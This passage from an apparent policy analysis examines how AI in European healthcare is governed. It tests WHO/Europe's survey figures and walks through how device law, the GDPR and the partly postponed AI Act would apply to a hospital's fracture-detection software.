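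Strict rules can also lead software companies to avoid regulation. BioVox's *MDR and IVDR Revisions Bode Well for European Medtech Innovation* reports that some companies have delayed certification or removed functions from their products so that the products don't legally count as medical devices. Patients then get a less capable tool that has passed fewer checks. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from an industry group, but opponents of simplification should take the possibility seriously.

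All these figures concern device law, because the AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet applied to any device. They make a good case for faster certification, but they can't show how much time the AI Act would add. Taking devices out of the Act would not shorten the current wait either, but other parts of the Commission's revision might, such as its plan to end the compulsory renewal of certificates every five years.

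There are only forecasts of the burden of the AI Act itself. DIGITALEUROPE estimates that the two parallel systems would cost 2.2 million European manufacturers €31 billion over five years, and that a firm with 50 employees would pay almost €600,000 upfront if it added an AI safety component to a product. The €31 billion covers machinery, electronics and other industries as well as medical devices. It averages about €14,000 per manufacturer, so most would pay far less than the firm in the example.

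### Two cures for legal uncertainty

Both sides complain of legal uncertainty, which many governments in WHO's survey rated a major barrier. A manufacturer may be unsure whether an update needs a new assessment because the law is vague, or because two laws use different tests. Industry wants one law so that there is only one test to meet. CPME and HOPE are worried about vague rules. They value the AI Act because it sets out what notified bodies should look for in an AI device, and they fear that without it the same software could pass with one notified body and fail with another.

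Fixing either problem can make the other worse. If the EU removes devices from the AI Act, manufacturers will have only the general wording of device law until the Commission writes something more precise. If it keeps both laws, the two definitions of an important change remain. The July letter recommends official guidance on how the laws fit together, some of which already exists, and the OECD recommends consolidated guidance. Guidance would help a hospital lawyer who finds the rules hard to follow, but it can't change the wording of either law, so it would be of limited use where the two really conflict.

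In the Commission's deployment study, 34 of 51 health professionals called regulatory guidance and clearer roles good practice, and 41 of 51 said the same of guidance on users' responsibilities and liability. They evidently want the rules explained, but that isn't evidence for having more or fewer laws.

### Where the positions part

Industry and its opponents agree, at least in public, that medical AI needs good data, human oversight and monitoring. They disagree about whether the Commission would add these requirements to device law quickly and in full. Legislators could settle much of this disagreement by bringing the new requirements into force before removing the old ones. Hospitals' duties would still be in dispute, because device law mainly covers manufacturers.

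The two sides also disagree about who should bear the risk while the evidence is poor. Industry emphasises patients who wait for a useful tool, while doctors' and consumer groups emphasise patients exposed to a faulty one. Good trials could show how large each group is, but society would still have to decide how many delayed diagnoses to accept to prevent one wrong diagnosis.

WHO/Europe focuses mainly on a different stage than either side does. The dispute in Brussels is largely about what a manufacturer must prove before sale, whereas Kluge's demands concern national strategies, liability and staff who already use the tools. A hospital could have untrained staff and no monitoring whichever side wins. The result also won't affect most of the region's 26 non-EU countries unless they choose to follow EU law. The doctors' and consumer groups are closer to WHO/Europe on this than industry is,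 because they want to keep the AI Act's duties for hospitals.

The sharpest factual disagreement is between WHO/Europe and the Commission. Kluge said AI is spreading faster than countries can govern it, while the Commission's study describes its adoption as slow. Both may be right, because WHO's survey also counted pilot projects, which most of a country's doctors may never have used.

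## How wide the gap between use and oversight is

Kluge's figures on the gap all come from one survey of governments, so they depend on what WHO/Europe asked and what the governments counted. The answers support his claims strongly on liability and fairly well on monitoring. They support him less on use, because more than half of the countries he described as "already deploying AI in diagnostics" had only pilot projects or informal use.

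### How WHO/Europe ran the survey

Adib and colleagues describe the method in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, WHO's own peer-reviewed journal. WHO/Europe wrote a 60-item questionnaire with tick-boxes and space for explanations and links, and kept it open to all 53 countries for about nine months. Each government named a coordinator, who found national experts and put together one response for the country. WHO staff checked the responses and asked the coordinators about anything unclear or inconsistent. Only Bosnia and Herzegovina, Monaco and Turkmenistan did not reply.

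Only three of the 53 countries did not respond, so non-response hardly affects the results. Even if all three had a health-specific AI strategy, the total would rise only from four of 50 to seven of 53. A more serious problem, and the main stated limitation, is that the survey defined its terms loosely and each country interpreted them for itself. One ministry might count a six-month trial in a single hospital as use of AI, while another might not.

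The answers also depended on what the coordinator and the experts knew. WHO/Europe verified answers against documents, which works well for a law or a strategy. But a health ministry may have no document listing the software in every radiology department, so the survey is probably more reliable on rules than on use.

The oldest answers may have been two years old when Kluge spoke, and Ireland's was out of date. The Journal's *Stronger safeguards needed as AI healthcare grows in Europe, WHO warns* named Ireland among the countries already using AI-assisted diagnosis, but it had no health-specific AI strategy when it answered. It launched one on 11 March 2026, according to the Irish public health service's announcement, *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare* (HSE, 2026). Unless one of the original four countries had dropped its strategy, the share Kluge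 gave as 8% was at least 10% by July.

### What the governments counted as use

The survey asked about seven uses of AI and how far each had developed. Novillo Ortiz gives the number of countries at each stage:

| Use of AI | Established | Pilot | Informal | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted diagnosis | 15 | 14 | 3 | 32 |
| Patient chatbots | 12 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Administrative and logistical tasks | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
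| Symptom checkers and treatment support | 7 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| Risk prediction | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| Surgery and robotics | 5 | 9 | 3 | 17 |
| Remote monitoring of patients | 3 | 10 | 3 | 16 |

*AI integration in healthcare* (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025) defines use as established if a country had used the technology for the past two years and planned to continue. Informal use meant that a few clinics or hospitals used it without formal processes or policies, while pilots were still trials.

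Kluge's "nearly two-thirds" for diagnostics is correct if it counts every country with any use, but only 15 of 50 countries (30%) had established use. For patient chatbots, 12 of 50 (24%) did. Established use may not be widespread, because the survey did not measure how many hospitals had the software or how many patients it affected.

The chatbot figure is also easy to misread, because Kluge gave it straight after the diagnostics figure. Half of all 50 countries had chatbots, not half of the 32 that used AI-assisted diagnosis. The totals alone don't show how many countries had both, which could be anywhere from seven to 25.

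The totals are less certain because of how Germany was counted. Dell'Anna and Yilmaz report that it did not take part in this section of the survey, yet WHO/Europe calculated the percentages from all 50 countries. Germany, the region's largest health market with more than 80 million people, is therefore counted as not using AI-assisted diagnosis, whether or not its hospitals use it.

The closest outside check is the OECD's *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), which covers 38 mostly wealthy countries, 28 of them in the WHO European Region. Based on interviews, it reports that all OECD members use AI in health administration. Only 20 countries told WHO/Europe that they did. Some may have started after the survey closed, but the difference is large enough to suggest that ministries overlooked tools their hospitals already had. The OECD also found that only 10% of medical imaging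 applications were in use nationwide. WHO's survey may therefore have missed some countries that use AI and made the use it did record look more extensive than it was.

### Strategies

Seven more countries were developing a health-specific strategy when they answered. Adib and colleagues found that 33 countries had a cross-sector AI strategy and eight were preparing one, leaving nine with neither a strategy nor plans for one. Every western European country had a cross-sector strategy, as did about 80% of countries in eastern and northern Europe. None of the four Central Asian countries that answered had one, although three were developing one.

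Kluge was right to treat the two kinds of strategy separately, but the article he co-wrote does not rank one above the other. It argues that a health-specific strategy allows tailored governance and faster implementation but may lead to fragmented rules. A cross-sector strategy can provide common standards and shared infrastructure, but it is slower to carry out and may neglect the health system's needs. The article adds that researchers have hardly studied why countries choose one or the other. It is much more cautious than Kluge's opening in Lisbon, where his main evidence of poor governance was the lack of a health-specific strategy.

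WHO and the OECD also disagree on which countries have a health-specific AI strategy. The OECD credits five countries in the region with a strategy or action plan: Finland, France, Ireland, Norway and Spain. Only Finland is also among WHO's four. Of WHO's other three, the OECD says that Sweden has only partly met its definition and that Slovakia has no such strategy, and it does not assess Andorra, which is not a member. Dates explain some of the differences, such as Ireland's, but probably not Norway's, because its plan covers 2024 and 2025, when the survey was open. Counting every country on either list gives eight, or 16% of the survey's respondents, which is twice Kluge's figure but still a small minority.

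The OECD compared these plans and found that only France's fully provides for continuous assessment of AI tools after they are introduced. Ireland's and Spain's do so partly, and Finland's and Norway's do not. A country can therefore have a plan, and so fall outside Kluge's 92%, without planning to check whether its AI tools still work.

Only about a quarter of countries had funded priorities for AI in health, partly because many had not set any. Galvin (2025), in *Europe is rolling out AI in health care without sufficient patient protections*, reports that 26 countries had set priorities and 14 had allocated money to them.

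### Laws, liability and monitoring

Adib and colleagues describe 23 countries both as having reviewed their laws and policies for gaps on AI and as being in the process of doing so. Kluge's statement that fewer than half had assessed their legal frameworks is therefore accurate, and perhaps slightly generous, since some of those reviews may not have been finished.

The figure of ten countries with new health-specific AI laws is less clear. In answer to another question, only four countries said they had issued specific legislation on the governance and oversight of AI in health, while 18 said they were preparing it. The ten therefore probably include countries whose laws were still drafts, though they may also include countries with laws on other aspects of AI. The OECD's figure is lower still, at one of its 38 members (3%).

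The figure of four countries with liability standards is also generous, because Adib and colleagues include countries that had only published guidance on how existing liability rules apply to AI. Yet nearly all governments saw clear liability rules as "a key enabler" of AI, according to the survey report quoted in UN News' *UN calls for legal safeguards for AI in healthcare*. Only five countries had a policy on how people affected by AI can file a complaint, so in most of the region a patient who suspects that software misread her scan may find no specific procedure for doing so, though she can presumably still use the ordinary complaints system.

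Kluge understated the lack of ethical guidance. He said almost 40% of countries had none, which matches the 19 that had not introduced any. But only 14 had issued guidelines, four of them specific to health. The other 17 were in neither group, presumably because their guidance was still in preparation or the coordinator was unsure. If those 17 are included, 72% of countries had not issued ethical guidelines on AI that apply to health.

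Three countries had legal requirements for generative AI in the health sector, while 25 had patient chatbots. Some of those chatbots probably followed fixed scripts and would not need such rules. But the survey closed in March 2025, and many health services have since had access to much more capable generative systems.

The clearest weakness is in monitoring tools after they enter use. According to Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 27 countries had at least one agency responsible for assessing and approving AI systems in health. Adib and colleagues found that only 12 had an agency responsible for monitoring their use, and 13 more were developing one. Twelve countries had requirements for post-market monitoring, but they may not be the same 12, because the survey asked about those requirements separately. A government can require manufacturers to monitor their products without making any agency responsible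 for reading the results.

Other minimum requirements were only slightly more common. Thirteen countries required clear scientific explanations and validation of AI products, 14 required risk management throughout a product's life, and 17 required proper documentation. The most common requirement, found in 23 countries, concerned accountability for data. Only 13 countries had policies on how the health sector should buy, develop and use AI.

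The 12 countries that offered training at work all included doctors, but only eight included nurses and only five included medical technicians. These figures probably miss some courses that universities or hospitals run on their own.

Fewer countries also consulted patients and the public about AI than consulted developers and healthcare providers. Of the 36 countries that answered a question on consultation, 27 had consulted developers, 27 had consulted healthcare providers, 15 had consulted patient associations, and eight had consulted the wider public.

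### The 86% figure for legal uncertainty

Countries rated each of 12 barriers to adopting AI as of major, moderate, minor or no importance. For legal uncertainty, 24 chose major and 19 chose moderate. WHO/Europe added the two together to get 43 countries, or 86%, and wrongly announced in November 2025 that they had all called legal uncertainty "the primary barrier". UN News made the same mistake when it called legal uncertainty the "top barrier" for 43 countries. A country that rated legal uncertainty as moderate and cost as major would be counted in the 86%.

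More countries still rated legal uncertainty a major barrier than any other, but the lead over cost was just 24 countries to 23. Including moderate ratings widens it to 43 against 39. The survey is therefore good evidence that unclear law worries most governments, but the small lead is only weak evidence that it worries them more than cost does.

The 98% of countries that cited better patient care as a motive probably includes some that gave it a weaker rating. Dell'Anna and Yilmaz report that 70% rated it of major relevance, followed by pressure on staff (62%) and inefficiency (54%). Only 38% rated reducing inequalities that highly.

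### EU members and the other countries

WHO/Europe's EU report of April 2026 contains no newer answers. All 27 EU members had taken part in the original survey, and UNRIC gives their rates of use as 74% for AI-assisted diagnosis and 63% for patient chatbots, which means about 20 and 17 countries. Subtracting these from the regional totals gives the figures for everyone else:

| | EU members (27) | Other respondents (23) |
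|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted diagnosis | about 20 (74%) | about 12 (52%) |
| Patient chatbots | about 17 (63%) | about 8 (35%) |
| Health-specific AI strategy | 3 (11%) | 1 (4%) |

The EU members are well ahead on both kinds of use, and the AI Act and EU device law apply directly in those countries. Much of the use Kluge described is therefore in places with more binding law than his figures on national strategies suggest. The other 23 countries range from Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to Tajikistan, so their average is a poor guide to any one of them.

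WHO/Europe presented the survey's EU results much more cheerfully than its regional ones. In November it warned about missing legal safety nets, but in April it wrote of "strong and consistent momentum" and of countries building the foundations for safe use. The better EU figures justify part of the change in tone. The European Commission also funded the EU report, under a multi-year agreement with WHO/Europe, and may have preferred a more encouraging account.

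### France and Italy

WHO/Europe also published country profiles from the survey. According to the Western Balkans Info Hub's *Artificial Intelligence for Health in the WHO European Region*, they cover six themes, including regulation, workforce training, health data and barriers to adoption. The answers from France and Italy show how much can be lost in the regional totals.

France and Italy both reported all seven uses of AI. Dell'Anna and Yilmaz list diagnosis, surgery and symptom checkers as established in France, with the other four in pilots. In Italy, all seven uses were informal. Kluge's figures don't show this difference, because both countries count towards the 32 with AI-assisted diagnosis and the 25 with patient chatbots. Neither country had a health-specific strategy at the time.

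France and Italy probably have quite different problems. A French hospital with an established diagnostic service at least knows that the service exists and can ask somebody to evaluate it. In Italy, a radiologist might use fracture software that her department acquired, with no formal policy on who checks its results. If the software began to miss fractures, the health ministry might not know which hospitals to warn. Informal use is weak evidence that AI has spread widely, but it is the kind of use most likely to escape oversight. Only three countries reported informal use for diagnosis, compared with seven for administrative tasks.

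The United Kingdom falls between the two. Its patient chatbots were established, while all its other uses were informal or in trials.

### The smallest gap that fits the answers

Kluge compared the share of countries that use AI with the share that have a strategy. A better measure would be the number of countries that use AI-assisted diagnosis without a given safeguard. The published totals do not include this number, but they are enough to calculate a minimum. For example, 32 countries use AI-assisted diagnosis and 12 have an agency that monitors AI in healthcare. Even if all 12 are among the 32, at least 20 countries use the technology without such an agency.

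The same subtraction works for other safeguards, and it can be repeated for the 15 countries where AI-assisted diagnosis was established:

| Safeguard | Countries that have it | Minimum without it among the 32 users | Minimum without it among the 15 established users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability standards or guidance | 4 | 28 | 11 |
| Training before qualification | 10 | 22 | 5 |
| Training at work | 12 | 20 | 3 |
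| Agency that monitors AI use | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| Post-market monitoring requirements | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| Ethical guidelines | 14 | 18 | 1 |
| Review of existing law | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Agency that approves AI systems | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| Cross-sector AI strategy | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The gap in liability is large whether or not pilots are counted. At least 28 of the 32 countries with AI-assisted diagnosis had no national standards or guidance on liability for AI, including at least 11 of the 15 where its use was established. The gap in monitoring depends heavily on whether pilots are counted. At least 20 of the 32 countries had no monitoring agency, but among the 15 with established use, the number could be anywhere from three to 15. WHO/Europe has each country's answers and could easily settle this by publishing how many countries with established use lack each safeguard.

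Pilots should probably count as use when measuring the gap for some safeguards but not for others. A patient whose cancer goes unnoticed during a trial needs compensation as much as any other patient, so liability rules should exist from the start. A permanent national monitoring agency is less urgent when two hospitals are testing one product and researchers are already checking every result.

Even complete answers would describe only what exists at national level. A monitoring agency may have two employees and no power to demand data. The survey did not ask whether agencies had ever found a faulty tool or withdrawn one. Adib and colleagues also report that 32 of the 50 countries either had no policies on AI in health or were unsure whether they did. Governments that are unsure are unlikely to be enforcing a policy, but the combined figure doesn't show how many countries have none.

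Evidence from hospitals would be more informative, but there is little of it. Only about a third of the few hospital representatives in the European Commission's deployment study reported such monitoring, which suggests that hospitals have not generally made up for the lack of national monitoring with their own.

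## Which laws already apply to AI in healthcare

WHO/Europe's survey misses much of the law that hospitals already work under. Only 12 of 50 countries reported requirements for post-market monitoring of AI in health. But EU device law requires manufacturers to monitor any AI that counts as a medical device, and it applies directly in all 27 member states. So at least 15 EU countries have a binding rule that the survey didn't count, probably because their survey coordinators considered only national or AI-specific rules.

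The EU already has rules for diagnostic software, so "lack of rules" better describes some other kinds of AI. Several of the duties that would matter most in hospitals have not yet taken effect.

### An X-ray tool under device law

Suppose a Portuguese hospital buys software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease or injury. The maker's labels, instructions and advertising show what it intends. If they describe the software as helping clinicians find fractures, it is a medical device. Similar software sold only for filing images by body part probably would not be a medical device.

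The next step is to determine the software's risk class. The European Commission describes class I as low risk, IIa as low to medium, IIb as medium to high and III as high. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A fracture tool would therefore usually be in class IIa or IIb, since a missed crack in a finger may heal by itself but a missed hip fracture may not. Read literally, the rule would put most cancer software in class III, but under official guidance the class also depends on how much the software influences the decision.

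For software in any class above I, the company needs a certificate from a notified body, which the company chooses and pays. The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines technical files, though for classes IIa and IIb it may check only a sample of the company's products. The notified body must return at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. With the certificate, the company can put the CE mark on its software and sell it throughout the EU.

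The file must contain clinical evidence, but for this tool it doesn't have to come from a trial with patients. The company might run the software on 2,000 stored X-rays whose diagnoses specialists have already agreed on. It may also rely on published studies or on data from an equivalent product. A test on stored images can show how many fractures the software finds, but not whether patients do better when a tired doctor uses it at night.

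After the sale, the company must collect data on how the software performs and summarise its safety in a report every year for class IIb and at least every two years for class IIa. It must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered serious harm.

These deadlines only help if the manufacturer hears about the incident. Manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor their products, but hospitals have most of the information. When the software and the doctor both miss a fracture, the patient may return two weeks later to a different doctor, who sees an ordinary human mistake. EU law requires governments to encourage hospitals and health professionals to report incidents, but each country decides whether reporting is mandatory for them.

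Some diagnostic software has not yet been through all these steps. Under the previous device law, makers could place certain programs in the lowest class and certify them without a notified body. A company that did so before 26 May 2021 may keep selling such a program until the end of 2028 if it applied for a new certificate in time and has not significantly changed the design. A hospital could therefore legally buy diagnostic software that no independent body had approved in December 2026. The EU has extended these transition periods several times to prevent shortages, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

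### Patient data and the European Health Data Space

An X-ray with a patient's name on it is health data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects more strictly than most personal data. A hospital needs a legal basis to process the image. If an AI company analyses images on its own servers, the hospital also needs a contract limiting what the company may do with them, and must usually assess the risks to patients' privacy first. A company that wants to keep the images to train the next version of its AI needs its own legal basis.

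Data protection law comes closest to covering the whole WHO European Region. Adib and colleagues cite an earlier WHO report which found that every country in the region had a privacy law and that 48 of 53 had legislation protecting data in electronic health records. They add that AI is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, because developers want large datasets and the GDPR requires them to use no more personal data than they need. The GDPR also does little to establish whether an AI tool works, so a hospital could handle every image lawfully and still rely on fracture-detection software that misses one fracture in four.

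The European Health Data Space, a more recent EU law on the use and exchange of health records, entered into force in March 2025, but most of its practical effects will come later. From March 2029, researchers and companies will be able to ask national bodies for access to health data for purposes that include training and testing AI. They will have to work with the data in a secure computing environment, and patients will be able to opt out. The fracture tool's maker could then test it on patients from several countries, though the law does not require this. Such testing might reveal weaknesses that would not show up in one hospital's images. The law also sets technical requirements for electronic record systems, and AI products that claim to work with those systems must meet the rules on data exchange. Many countries already have some of the necessary institutions. Adib and colleagues found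 that 34 of 50 had a health data authority and 33 had a data hub, and all but one of the hubs held data on hospital inpatients.

### Which AI Act duties are in force

The AI Act applies in stages. Under the Act, the fracture tool is a high-risk AI system because it is a medical device that needs a notified body's certificate. A class I program that its maker can certify alone is not high-risk on these grounds.

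The Act's general rules already apply to the hospital and its suppliers, but its high-risk duties did not yet apply in December 2026. The EU had postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists the new dates.

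| AI Act rules | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | In force, with new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material since 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | February 2025 | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine | August 2026 | In force |
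| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Even specialists have trouble keeping up with these dates. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas et al., 2026), published in October, still gave August 2026 as the start of the main high-risk duties, though it mentioned longer transition periods for some products.

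The rule on AI literacy matters most for Kluge's argument, because it already gives every EU hospital that uses AI a legal duty related to training. The original text required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. The amended text requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. A short online course for radiologists might well be enough. This is much less than the training Kluge wants, but an EU hospital that uses AI and does nothing to support AI literacy breaches the law, whatever its government's strategy.

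From August 2028, the fracture tool's maker would have to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, automatic logs and human oversight. The hospital would have to follow the maker's instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, monitor how the tool performs, warn the maker of risks and keep the logs for at least six months. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the full text of the Act, including these duties, with the changes marked.

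These duties address the problem WHO/Europe describes, in which nobody at the hospital checks the software, more directly than anything in device law. They would do less for the patient's right to know. The Act requires people to be told when high-risk AI helps make decisions about them and gives them a right to an explanation, but only for the uses on its own list, which does not include X-ray reading.

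Many products may also be exempt from the high-risk duties after 2028. Under the European Union's amending law, a company that lawfully sells the first unit of its fracture tool before the deadline can keep selling that model to new hospitals without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it is unclear how many public hospitals that would include.

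The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old designs as they are. If a company discovers that its tool often misses fractures in children and redesigns the software to fix this, it may become subject to all the high-risk duties, while a competitor that leaves a similar weakness alone does not. Device law makes this incentive weaker, because it would still oblige both companies to deal with a safety problem they knew about.

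The EU postponed the duties because, according to the European Commission, national authorities and assessment bodies were appointed late and technical standards were lacking. As a stopgap, the amending law lets notified bodies for devices assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. Unless the EU extends this period, these bodies will need a full AI Act designation by the time it ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties start for devices.

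Under the same law, the Commission can reduce duplication without removing devices from the Act. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as a particular AI Act requirement, and it may then limit that requirement. For example, it might decide that a fracture tool's existing risk management file is enough. The Commission must not reduce the overall level of protection.

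### The proposal to revise device law

The high-risk duties may never apply directly to most medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2025) would move device law from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. Products under Section A must comply with the Act as well as their own legislation, but almost none of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in products under Section B.

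The fracture tool would still be "high-risk" in name. *Medical AI at Risk*, a briefing for Health Action International (van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu, 2026), criticised amendments by two European Parliament committees that would have made the same change, because the label would lose the duties that give it meaning. The Act's wording supports this criticism. On a literal reading, the AI literacy rule would also stop applying to the fracture tool, because it is not among the few provisions that remain for Section B products.

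The EU has already made this move for machinery, but with a safeguard. Its amending law requires the Commission to add the corresponding AI requirements to machinery law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties would have begun. One stated reason for the deadline is to avoid "a legal gap". Legislators could do the same for medical devices, though this would leave the dispute over hospitals' duties unresolved.

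Parliament and the national governments have to agree before the proposal becomes law. In the Digital Omnibus negotiations, according to MedTech Europe, Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into product law, but the Council, which represents the governments, insisted on keeping both sets of requirements for devices and won. The governments have since shown more interest in a single framework for AI devices. In June 2026 the Council reported that several of them supported one, though some wanted to strengthen the Commission's powers to set AI requirements in device law.

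Parliament's public health committee approved a version of the revisions that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In June, Parliament expected to vote early in 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that it would vote in December. The governments adopted their common position on 8 December 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies with an interest in the result, welcomed parts of that position but warned that it would lower the safety requirements for AI.

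Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate a joint text, so the current device law and the AI Act both continue to apply. If a revision takes effect before August 2028, the fracture tool could move from one regime to the other without ever having to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Besides changing the treatment of AI, the proposal would loosen classification rules for certain devices, create special routes for breakthrough products and make timetables at notified bodies more predictable, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Several governments told the Council that they supported most of the simplifications individually but were cautious about the combined effect of so many.

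### What falls outside or between the laws

The fracture tool is an easy case because a company sells it for an obvious medical purpose. Other AI in the same hospital may face far fewer rules, even when its mistakes could do as much harm.

**Tools that hospitals build themselves.** Device law lets a hospital make and use its own software, such as a program that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, without a notified body or a CE mark. The program must still meet the general safety requirements. The hospital must have a suitable quality system, review its experience with the program and justify why no equivalent product on the market would do. It may not pass the program on to another legal entity. Because no notified body has to assess it, the program appears to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category for devices. This exemption is sensible for rare diseases that no company serves.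 But the people who check the program may be colleagues of those who built it, and a small hospital may have nobody else who understands it.

**Note-taking software.** A program that only transcribes a consultation is not normally a medical device, but one that also summarises it and suggests a diagnosis may well be. Tools that summarise without suggesting a diagnosis are harder to classify, because a summary that leaves out a patient's chest pain can still mislead the next doctor. Under NHS England guidance from April 2025, software that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to be a medical device, while software that only transcribes them is not. In the EU, a summarising tool that its maker presents as purely administrative could reach hospitals with no independent check of its accuracy. The AI Act would not usually class such a tool as high-risk, though the GDPR would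 still apply to the recording.

Whether an administrative or triage tool counts as a medical device can depend more on its intended purpose than on its technology. A score that predicts which patients will return to hospital is probably a medical device if its maker intends doctors to use it in treating individual patients. The same score may not be one if the maker sells it for planning how many beds to keep free, even though a nurse could still use it to decide whom to call first. The AI Act reduces this problem for emergency departments, because its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage whether or not the software is a medical device. The duties for these high-risk uses start in December 2027. A program that sorts routine appointment requests at a family doctor's practice is not on the list, though it may be a medical device if it assesses symptoms.

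A company must tell its notified body about a significant change to certified software and may need approval before releasing the change. The AI Act lets a company describe planned changes in advance, so a system that keeps learning within agreed limits does not need a new assessment each time. Software can also perform worse without changing, for example after a hospital replaces its X-ray machines, and this does not automatically lead to a new assessment. The hospital or the company has to notice the decline, and the AI Act does not require the hospital to look for it before August 2028.

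**General-purpose models.** Device law does not cover an ordinary chatbot if its maker does not intend it for medical use, even if many doctors use it to help diagnose patients. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, serious risks to society. They do not require the maker to show that the model can diagnose disease. If a doctor enters details that identify a patient, the hospital may be in breach of the GDPR. Its literacy duty should also lead it to warn staff about using chatbots for diagnosis, but meeting these obligations would not show whether the chatbot's answers were right.

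Better definitions could solve part of the problem with note-taking and triage software. They would help less with general-purpose models, because the law regulates a product by the purpose its maker sells it for, and a doctor can ask a chatbot anything. A hospital that provides an approved tool and forbids others probably has a better chance of controlling how doctors use chatbots than a regulator in Brussels does.

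### Countries outside the EU

Of the region's other 26 countries, Norway and Iceland apply EU device law because they belong to the European Economic Area. Türkiye has adopted similar device rules as part of its customs union with the EU. Elsewhere, quite different rules would apply to the fracture tool.

**United Kingdom.** Great Britain still relies on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow the EU directives that the Medical Device Regulation replaced. These rules place some diagnostic software in the lowest class, which lets makers certify it themselves. Great Britain also accepts many CE-marked products, so the Portuguese hospital's tool could be sold there under its EU certificate. Stricter duties on post-market monitoring took effect in June 2025. The UK has no general AI law comparable to the AI Act.

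In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare. Alastair Denniston, a professor of regulatory science, chairs it, and Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner, is his deputy. The MHRA asked the commission to advise on a new framework and planned to publish the recommendations in 2026. A call for evidence in December 2025 covered whether the current rules were adequate, how to keep patients safe as AI systems change, and how to divide responsibility between companies, health services and clinicians. These questions cover much of what Kluge complained about, but the commission can only advise, and ministers would have to change the 2002 regulations to make its proposals binding.

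**Switzerland.** Swiss device law closely follows the EU's, and Switzerland accepts EU certificates even though the EU stopped recognising Swiss ones in 2021. A Swiss hospital could therefore buy the fracture tool with much the same assurance as a Portuguese hospital. In February 2025, however, the Swiss government decided not to copy the EU's AI Act. It chose instead to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and amend existing laws sector by sector where necessary, and it planned to present a draft by the end of 2026. The AI Act's duties do not apply to Swiss hospitals, but Swiss companies that sell to EU hospitals must follow the Act.

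In **Kazakhstan**, a state expert body rather than a private notified body assesses devices before registration. The country also belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, whose common device rules cover medical software in Russia, Belarus, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. In November 2025 Kazakhstan's president signed a general law on AI, which took effect in January 2026. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans some manipulative uses and requires labels on AI-generated content. WHO/Europe's survey closed in March 2025, before the law was signed. Switzerland and the United Kingdom have no general AI law in force, but the fact that Kazakhstan has one doesn't show whether anyone checks the software used in its hospitals.

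### Absent, delayed and weakly enforced rules

In the EU, the gaps are mainly in products that fall just outside medical device law. Nobody has to show that a general-purpose chatbot gives doctors accurate answers, or that software that only transcribes and files notes will not lose an important detail. Outside the EU, the gaps vary widely. Some countries regulate medical software but place no duties on hospitals that use AI, which is roughly the EU's position until 2028.

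The most important delay is to those hospital duties, which would make a hospital responsible for monitoring how its AI performs. The EU has postponed them by a year, exempted many products already on sale, and begun to consider a change that could remove them entirely for devices. For hospitals that use diagnostic AI, this is the best legal argument for Kluge's claim that governance is falling behind. It differs from his own argument, though, because it has little to do with whether Portugal has a national strategy.

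Weak enforcement is harder to demonstrate, because a rule that nobody enforces leaves few records. The clearest sign is the delay in naming AI Act authorities, which governments had to do by August 2025 and which the Commission was still reporting as late that November. Penalties for breaking the literacy rule can have little effect in a country with no authority ready to impose them. Device law has had authorities for years, but they depend on incident reports from manufacturers, who depend on hospitals that often don't monitor their tools. Madeira and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which a triage model meets every technical requirement but the hospital introduces it without training staff, testing it locally or deciding what to do when it fails.

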